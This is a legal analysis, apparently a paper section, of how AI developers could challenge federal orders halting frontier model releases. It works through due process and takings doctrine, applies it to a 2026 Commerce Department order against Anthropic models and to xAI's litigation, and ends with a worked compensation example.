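Even if a developer cannot prove retaliation and a judge does not regard its model as speech, it can use the Fifth Amendment's due process clause to challenge how officials halted the release. The judge decides whether the developer lost an interest that the clause protects and, if so, how much procedure officials owed it. A developer that wins often gets only a proper hearing, and officials may then halt the release again.

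### What a developer can lose

Mark and Scher start from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a Wisconsin state university declined to renew an assistant professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him no hearing, because hoping for another year did not give him a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI developer's rights depend on when its entitlement begins. They doubt that courts would find an entitlement before a model exists, although money already spent on design might create an expectation. They advise Congress to define when the entitlement begins in any licensing law, and to give licences an expiry date.

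That advice suits a scheme in which the government grants permission to release a model. No general federal law requires a licence to do so today, so a lab that sells access is using its own property. Unlike Roth, who wanted something new from the state, a lab under a halt order loses something it already had.

The lab's claim is strongest in Case B, where an agency orders it to switch off a hosted model, because the lab already has contracts and a running business. In Case A, where the agency forbids it to post weights, the lab can still keep and use the file. It would therefore have to argue that owning something includes the right to give it away, or that publishing the weights is speech and so a protected liberty.

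Damage to a company's reputation can also trigger due process protections if the government takes away a legal right at the same time. Judge Lin found that the Department of War caused this kind of loss when it called Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from competing for federal work. A public halt order that described a lab as a danger to the country might have the same effect.

The government has a good answer to due process claims about exports. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), federal inspectors had rejected a merchant's tea because of its quality, and the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The Commerce Department could cite this against a claim over lost customers in Toronto, but it would help much less against a claim over the American customers whom Anthropic also had to cut off.

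Those customers would struggle to bring their own due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a Pennsylvania nursing home's right to public funding, and many residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the officials had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A business like Legion LegalTech would be in much the same position.

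### Mathews v. Eldridge and the June letter

Courts decide how much procedure the government owes by using *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he wanted a hearing before the payments ended. The Supreme Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough. Judges weigh three factors:

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
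2. The risk of a mistaken decision under the procedures officials used, and how much further safeguards would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and delay that those safeguards would bring.

The June 2026 letter is hard for the government to defend on due process grounds. Anthropic had a large interest at stake because it had to withdraw two models with no date for their return.

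The risk of a mistake was also considerable. Harvard Law Review describes a secret letter that was "issued without warning" and did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and it needed two weeks with Amazon's report to answer it fully. A day of discussion between engineers on both sides would have shown officials that the central fact was in dispute, though it would not have settled everything.

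The third factor favours the government, because a hostile intelligence service can do a lot with a few hours of access. But a short delay is less dangerous with a hosted model than with published weights, since the developer can still switch off the hosted model the next day.

The government could also argue that Anthropic was warned, since Sacks says officials first asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A court would want to know whether those conversations covered the reason Lutnick later gave, use by foreign military intelligence. Lin addressed a similar argument about the supply chain label. She wrote that Anthropic knew the department disliked its contract terms but had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk.

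### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) is the best precedent for a lab. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered the company to sell them.

Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but they had not shown the company the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Before the President acted, the government should have told Ralls what decision it was considering, given it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply. National security justified withholding only the classified material.

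The government also argued that Ralls took a risk by completing the purchase without first asking CFIUS to review it. The court replied that Ralls had acquired its property under state law and did not lose constitutional protection by skipping a voluntary review. A lab that released a model without using the voluntary testing framework in the President's June executive order could make the same argument.

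The D.C. Circuit returned to the subject in August 2026, when it reversed a ruling in the Defense Department's favour (Garcia, 2026). The department had put Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", without prior warning according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026). Nine days later, Lin applied the decision, reading it to require officials to notify a company first, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written answer, unless they show a particular need for urgency. An American lab should be entitled to the same process if a Chinese manufacturer is.

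Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's dispute with the department, which controlled when it installed each new version of Claude. But a month later, the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim over the other supply chain label. Katsas wrote that the department had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. The statute behind that label lets officials act before giving notice if an urgent national security interest requires it. Officials who halt a model and explain why within days therefore have a reasonable chance of defeating a due process claim in Washington, although they might lose before a judge who shares Lin's view of urgency.

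### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Supreme Court has long let officials act without a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Court held that they did not have to hold a hearing first, because someone might eat the meat in the meantime. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner could sue for the meat's value.

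*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved orders closer to a halt order. A federal statute required inspectors to stop any mining operation at once if it endangered the public or threatened significant and imminent environmental harm. Mining companies complained that inspectors had issued some orders wrongly, but the Court upheld the power because the statute gave inspectors fairly specific criteria and gave companies a quick way to object. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and a shutdown order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine.

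Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an AI emergency in the same way, since a dangerous model could do far more harm than diseased food. They contrast this with *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might have been at fault in an accident before suspending the driver's licence. They think a lab would normally be entitled to a similar hearing before losing a licence for its model.

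They are probably right about a real emergency, but the argument depends on more than the size of the danger. An inspector can open a barrel and smell the poultry, whereas engineers may disagree about what a jailbreak proves. The warehouse could also recover its money, while a lab would find it very hard to get damages from the federal government for a mistaken shutdown. A later hearing is therefore worth less to the lab unless it comes quickly.

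Due process sets no fixed deadline for the hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but rejected the procedure for challenging it, because a trainer could serve the whole penalty before anyone ruled on his objection. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted up to 90 days between a suspended bank president's request for a hearing and a decision. A grand jury had already indicted him, which made a baseless suspension less likely.

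A lab could fairly argue that the June letter had no comparable support. Without an independent check on the evidence, a wait of two or three weeks for a decision is probably defensible, but 90 days is doubtful, especially when a rival may release a newer model in the meantime. Officials could make the order easier to defend by giving it an expiry date, as Congress did for orders against mines.

### Vague standards

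A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. The Federal Communications Commission fined ABC stations about $1.24 million for showing a woman's bare buttocks for seven seconds in a police drama. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set the fines aside because the commission's policy when the episode aired had not warned broadcasters that so brief an image could be indecent.

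Lutnick relied on an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence uses. No developer could have known from those words before 12 June that it needed a licence to let a Canadian use a chatbot. If Commerce had tried to punish Anthropic for access it gave on 10 June, the company would have had an excellent defence. But Lutnick told Anthropic what to stop before he threatened any penalty, so it did not have to guess what the order prohibited.

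The complaint about arbitrary enforcement is stronger. The word "unacceptable" sets no threshold for how likely the diversion must be or how much harm it must cause. The mining statute in *Hodel* at least required the harm to be significant and imminent. Even so, courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can ask the agency to clarify its rules. Courts require much more precision when a rule restricts speech, so a vagueness claim would help a lab far more if it had already shown that the First Amendment covers its model.

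xAI has tried the argument against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge rejected it, according to AI CERTs, noting that the company had used the disputed terms throughout its own court papers.

### Why substantive due process offers little

Substantive due process protects certain rights even if the government's procedure is faultless. Those rights include marriage and the custody of one's children, but courts have refused since the 1930s to give business freedom the same status. Mark and Scher find no right to technological innovation in American history and tradition. The order would therefore need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and a judge may uphold it for a reason that officials never gave.

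A lab that officials single out could bring an equal protection claim instead. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue because she had alleged no rational basis for the difference. Mark and Scher think an AI company would rarely win such a claim. An agency could usually defeat it by showing that it had tested the lab's model and found a problem.

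### The route to court under the export statute

The export statute exempts Commerce's export functions from ordinary judicial review and from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and formal hearings. A developer therefore has to rely largely on the Constitution for procedural protections that many other federal agencies must provide by statute.

Commerce's regulations allow an internal appeal, normally to the head of BIS. He reports to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter. Due process requires an impartial decision-maker, and a company could reasonably doubt that the head of BIS would overrule the Secretary.

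The developer could still take its constitutional claim to a judge. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a CIA employee who was fired after telling the agency he was gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it advisable, so the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the dismissal met that standard. But it allowed the man's constitutional claims to continue, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Under the text of the statute in *Ralls*, courts could not review the President's actions, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the due process claim.

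A company that wins on due process may still be bound by the order. The D.C. Circuit told the government to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and consider its response, but did not cancel the order to sell. Lin went further and set the supply chain label aside, but she had also found that the label exceeded the department's statutory powers. That claim is much harder to bring under the export statute.

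### Evidence that only the judge sees

If officials rely on classified intelligence, they can show it to the judge alone. The D.C. Circuit approved this in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), a case about an Iranian opposition group that the government had listed as a terrorist organization. The group had a right to see only the unclassified material.

The Ninth Circuit has asked for somewhat more. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Treasury had frozen the assets of a charity in Oregon. The court let the Treasury use secret evidence, but said it should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the documents. The charity still lost on this point because the court thought the extra information would not have changed the result.

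A lab may be better placed than that charity to contest the government's evidence. Secret evidence is most likely to concern who has been using a model, such as a Chinese intelligence unit. But if officials describe the tests they used to see whether the model can break into a network, the lab can run the same tests. In the supply chain case, the department filed its whole record publicly, so it could not easily argue that secrecy had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice.

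### Getting an injunction in time

The leading case on preliminary injunctions is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales, even if the groups had shown that harm was likely. A judge asked to suspend a security order would similarly weigh the harm to the lab against the government's security needs.

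Lost sales do not normally count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. A company halted by the federal government can argue that its losses are irreparable if it has no realistic claim for damages. If the order restricts speech, the company can also cite *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm.

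Anthropic got different results in its two cases against the Department of War. In March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction and wrote that the lack of notice "likely violated its due process rights" (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply-chain-risk label challenged in the other case, though it accepted that some irreparable harm was likely (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but Anthropic did not get a decision until late September, more than six months after it sued.

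### What delay cost xAI

xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images shows how a company can lose the early stages without a ruling on its constitutional argument. The state enacted the law on 7 May 2026, to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, refused on 31 July, because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. He had asked the two sides to agree on a temporary arrangement, but they could not.

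He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI "would have acted more quickly" if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply". He called the constitutional issues complex, MPR News reported, but left them for later. AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

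Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes this emphasis on timing. It argues that the law is plainly too broad, since it applies even to people who alter pictures of themselves. The criticism has some merit, because a company's delay in filing is weak evidence of whether users are losing a constitutional right. But xAI had almost three months to file and left the judge two days to rule on a new kind of law.

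xAI eventually got its injunction. The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports, so nobody can tell whether the appeals judges disagreed with Frank about the delay. In the meantime xAI had spent two months exposed to the law's penalties. For a lab with a new model, two months offline could be a large part of the time before a better one replaces it.

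### When the government withdraws the order

Withdrawing an order does not always make a lawsuit over it moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American citizen sued because officials had put him on the No Fly List. They later removed him and said they would not relist him based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, because that promise did not show they would keep him off the list if he did the same things again.

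*Fikre* would have helped Anthropic if it had sued over the June letter. Commerce lifted the controls without conceding that they had been unlawful, and Lutnick had earlier reserved the right to change them. The government would have argued that the reason for the order no longer applied because Anthropic had since installed a new filter. That is a stronger argument than the government had in *Fikre*, but Commerce could still have sent another letter if someone defeated the new filter.

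The exception for brief disputes that are likely to recur would be harder to use. An 18-day order is clearly short enough, but the next order might concern a different model with different abilities, and a judge could regard that as a new dispute. The company would do better to challenge a practice that would be the same each time, such as Commerce halting a model without first showing the developer the unclassified evidence.

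## Takings: whether the government must pay for a halted model

A lab that cannot get a halt order lifted may still be able to make the government pay for it. Under the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, the government can normally take private property for public use, but it must pay "just compensation". It can owe compensation even for a restriction it has already withdrawn.

### Payment instead of an injunction

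The Tucker Act lets owners sue the federal government for compensation. A company seeking more than $10,000 must sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and normally cannot cancel an agency's order. Other courts will rarely block a federal order on takings grounds, because the Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that there is no basis for an injunction as long as the owner can get compensation afterwards. The Takings Clause can therefore make a halt expensive for the government, but the model stays off during the lawsuit.

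A court may strike down a law on takings grounds if owners have no way to claim payment. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes one such case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The federal government avoids this problem because the Tucker Act lets owners sue it for payment.

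A lab that thinks the order is illegal must still argue its takings claim on the assumption that the government acted lawfully. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, repeated this rule in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Under 28 U.S.C. § 1500, the Court of Federal Claims also cannot hear the claim if the lab already has a suit over the same facts in another court. A lab that first asks a district judge to suspend the order must therefore usually finish that case before it can seek compensation.

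### Whether weights are property

Musser thinks copyright does not protect a model's weights, because copyright requires a human author and a mathematical process produces the weights. Trade secret law does protect them, as long as the lab keeps them secret.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the takings clause if state law treats it as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data in order to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public. Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on when the company had submitted the data:

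- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not mention disclosure and the agency had promised nothing. Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. If the agency broke that guarantee, it would have to pay.
- From 1 October 1978, the statute told companies how the agency could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms.

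Congress could apply the same lesson to a licensing law for models by stating from the start what officials may do with the information they collect. Musser recommends this, but notes that some scholars think the government cannot make companies give up property rights in return for a licence.

*Monsanto* is less useful against an order that only keeps a model off the market. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because nobody else has it, and a halt order leaves the weights secret. In Case A, where the agency forbids a lab to post its weights, posting them would have ended the trade secret, so the lab would be demanding payment for being stopped from giving its property away.

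xAI has used the takings clause to challenge California's law on training-data summaries. It claims both that the state is appropriating its secrets outright and that the law unjustifiably reduces their value, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general summaries would reveal any secret. Musser reports that the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

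### Seizure and compelled handover

A lab's claim is strongest if the government takes the weights for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of personal property, just as it must for land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court applied a similar rule to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, because the state had taken the owners' right to keep people out, even though the visits were brief.

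An order to hand over a copy of the weights is harder to classify, because the lab keeps the original. The lab could cite the Court's remark in *Monsanto* that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. If the military used the copy in its own operations, the lab should have a good claim. If officials only tested the copy for safety under a licensing law, they could cite a passage in *Cedar Point* that allows reasonable inspections as a condition of a licence.

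The clause would also be an obstacle to more ambitious plans. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, raised it against a proposal to reclaim AI companies' wealth for the public. The proposal's justification was that the companies built their models from everyone's writing and art.

Two wartime cases show why possession matters. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to keep them running during a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate an owner. The government had also ordered gold mines to close, hoping their workers and equipment would move to more essential mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the gold-mine owners nothing, partly because it had never occupied or used their mines. A halt order is much more like the gold-mine closures.

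### Loss of all economic use

A severe enough restriction on property can be a regulatory taking, even if the government takes nothing for itself. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

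It is doubtful whether this rule extends beyond land. Justice Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if they can profit only by selling it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that traders had acquired legally. It reasoned that the traders could still keep, donate or exhibit them. The two judges in the *Philip Morris* majority disagreed about whether the *Lucas* rule covers trade secrets. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, concludes that the rule still applies only to land, despite broad language in *Horne* about treating all property alike.

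The D.C. Circuit avoided the question when TikTok argued in 2024 that the law against it was a taking. The court found no total loss, because TikTok could still sell its codebase, brand and user base. It also blamed China's export rules, not the American statute, for the difficulty of selling the whole business. *TakeTok* argues instead that only TikTok's American property should count and that a ban would make that property worthless, though the paper would still deny compensation for other reasons.

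A lab would rarely meet the *Lucas* standard anyway, because a company that cannot sell access to a model can usually still use it to write software or help train a successor.

### The Penn Central balance

Most claims over a halt order would depend on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court denied compensation, since the owners could still run the station at a reasonable profit. Courts now weigh three things:

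- *Economic impact.* In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit knew of no case in which an owner had won after losing less than half the property's value.
- *Reasonable investment-backed expectations.* The owner must have had good reason, when investing, to think that the government would not impose such a restriction.
- *The character of the action.* A claim is stronger if the government has done something close to a seizure, and weaker if it has imposed a general rule that benefits the public.

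The first of these depends on what the court counts as the property. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court treated two neighbouring lots as one, partly because a reasonable owner would have expected them to be treated that way. A lab would ask the court to measure the loss against the halted model alone, while the government would prefer to measure it against the lab's whole range of models, especially if they share training data and customers can switch between them. The lab's argument seems stronger if the model has its own name and price, but no court has decided the point.

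### Temporary halts

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a total loss, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. Owners could still seek compensation under the *Penn Central* test, and the Court suggested that judges should be sceptical of bans lasting more than a year.

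This reasoning fits software badly, because a frontier model would be obsolete after a 32-month ban, while a lakeside plot would still be there. The Court measures a ban against the whole life of the property, and a lab could argue that this approach supports payment for even a fairly short halt. A one-year halt, for example, would take up two-thirds of a model's commercial life if that life were 18 months.

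This argument would not have helped Anthropic much against the June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days. *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993) is even less favourable, because the Federal Circuit denied compensation for a 90-day suspension of permits to import rifles. If officials had instead taken over Fable 5 and used it for 18 days, the government would probably have owed Anthropic compensation, since even a temporary physical taking requires payment.

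### Public harms and trades that depend on permits

The government's oldest defence comes from *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned the production of beer, which cut the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it forbids a use that it has validly declared harmful to public health, morals or safety. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down their cedar trees, without compensating them for the trees' value, because the trees spread a disease to nearby apple orchards.

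An agency that found a model was helping people attack hospitals would naturally cite both cases. But in *Lucas*, Scalia warned that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. The Federal Circuit raised a similar problem in *McCutchen*. The government may take property only for a public use, and the Supreme Court has said that public use extends as far as the state's power to protect public welfare. If the government never had to pay when it used that power, the takings clause would seem to cover little or nothing. The Federal Circuit left the question open.

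The government has a stronger defence if the lab's business depended on official permission from the start. Mitchell Arms had permits to import about 9,000 Yugoslav rifles. In March 1989 it asked the firearms bureau whether it could rely on them. The bureau said yes, and Mitchell confirmed an order. The bureau then suspended the permits and later banned the rifles. The Federal Circuit denied compensation because the right to sell the rifles in America had come only from the permits. Mitchell still owned the rifles and could export them, modify them or sell them to some government agencies.

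In the Federal Circuit's *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), importers lost a similar claim after President Clinton banned imports of Chinese munitions. The court quoted the *Legal Tender Cases* (1870), in which the Supreme Court said that an embargo can ruin merchants without requiring the government to pay them. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), engineers lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company because of American sanctions. Their claim failed too, partly because it was well known when they signed their contracts that relations with Libya were deteriorating.

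*McCutchen* concerned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the Justice Department decided that a 1986 ban on machine guns covered them, and owners had to destroy or surrender them. The Federal Circuit denied compensation because the ban was older than the devices, so the owners had never had a right to keep them. The court assumed, as it must in a takings case, that the department had read the statute correctly. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), five years after the plaintiffs destroyed their bump stocks, the Supreme Court held that the department had misread the statute.

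### What a lab could answer

A lab can distinguish most of these cases if the order affects American users. Mitchell needed a permit to import rifles, but no federal statute requires a general licence to run a model in the United States. In *United Nuclear Corp. v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit ruled for a company that had leased land to mine uranium and could not get approval for its mining plan. The court later explained in *Mitchell Arms* that the right to mine came with the lease, while the right to sell imported rifles came with the permit. A lab's right to use weights it has trained is more like the right to mine.

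*McCutchen* also requires a quite specific earlier restriction. The Federal Circuit distinguished the machine-gun ban, which described how a weapon works, from a statute that lets an agency regulate to pursue a broad goal. The export statute behind the June order looks more like the second kind. In a takings case, the lab could not use the Harvard Law Review's doubts about hosted access to argue that the order was unlawful, but it could argue that nobody training a model in 2025 would have read the rules as a ban on foreign customers.

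This argument is weakening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June order established that a company needs permission to release a frontier model. If labs now believe that, a court could say they trained their next models knowing the risk, much like the engineers in *Chang*.

A lab could also reply that it should not bear the whole loss if officials halt its model to give hospitals and banks time to repair their software. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the Takings Clause should keep the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public ought to share. The blog inversecondemnation used this principle to criticize the trial court's ruling against bump-stock owners, which left them alone to pay for society's change of mind about a product. The argument is fair, but the courts that rejected the weapons claims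 did not make the public share the owners' losses.

### Reliance on earlier approval

A lab probably wouldn't have a much stronger claim just because the government examined its model before release and raised no objection. Under *Monsanto*, an explicit government guarantee can create a reasonable expectation, but anything less has usually failed. The bump-stock owners had ten letters in which the firearms bureau had classified such devices as legal, but the bureau had warned in its handbook that it could change its position. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the government had encouraged a company to spend over $200 million on a plant to recycle plutonium, then refused to let it operate because of fears about nuclear proliferation. The Federal Circuit still denied compensation.

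Anthropic had given the government a preview of its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). But nobody has reported that the government promised not to interfere with the model. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes the voluntary review in the President's June executive order. That review grants no permission, so it gives a lab little to rely on.

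A lab that wants protection should get the commitment in a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then withdrew it. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. A clause promising compensation if officials halt an approved model would protect the lab far better than an informal email from a tester, provided the official who signed it had authority to do so.

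### A worked example

Suppose that a lab spends $1 billion training a model and expects it to earn $4 billion after running costs. The earnings would arrive evenly over two years, and 40 per cent would come from foreign users. Using the model only inside the company would be worth $800 million to the lab.

| Order | Expected earnings lost | Share lost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-day halt for all users | About $104 million | 2.6% | No payment |
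| Ban on foreign users for the model's whole life | $1.6 billion | 40% | Almost certainly no payment |
| Permanent ban on release, with internal use allowed | $3.2 billion | 80% | Probably no payment, but a serious claim |
| Order to delete the weights | $4 billion | 100% | A reasonable chance of payment |

The lab's loss from the 19-day halt is far too small to be a taking under *Penn Central*. Even if a new model earned three times its average rate in the first weeks, the lab would lose less than 8 per cent of the model's earnings.

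The ban on foreign users costs much more, but *B-West* and *Chang* weigh against compensation for lost foreign trade. If the lab could not check nationality and had to cut off Americans too, it would want compensation for those losses as well. The government could respond, as the D.C. Circuit did to TikTok, that something other than its order caused those losses. That argument is weaker if officials gave the lab 90 minutes to comply.

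Under a permanent ban on release, the lab loses most of the model's value, and some of its customers are Americans it needed no permit to serve. If the court compares the loss with the whole company's earnings, the share is much smaller. For a lab that expected $20 billion from all its products over the same two years, $3.2 billion is 16 per cent. The government would also cite *Allard* and *Central Eureka*, because the lab still has the weights and officials are not using them.

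The deletion order gives the lab its strongest claim of the four. The lab has nothing left to use or sell, and it has lost possession as completely as if officials had taken the file. It could also point out that locking the weights in offline storage would have protected the public nearly as well. The outcome is still uncertain. The trial court in *McCutchen* thought that ordering an owner to destroy property is not a physical taking, and the Federal Circuit declined to decide the question. In an emergency, for example if foreign hackers were about to steal the weights, the government could rely on *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil facilities the Army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached.

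A lab that won would receive less than $4 billion. Just compensation is normally the market price on the day of the taking, and a buyer would pay less than the expected earnings because those earnings are uncertain. If the lab could legally train the same model again in four months for another $1 billion, the lost weights would be worth at most about $1.7 billion, the cost of retraining plus four months of earnings. If the government could have banned the release without paying, it could argue that the deletion destroyed only the $800 million that the model was still worth inside the company.
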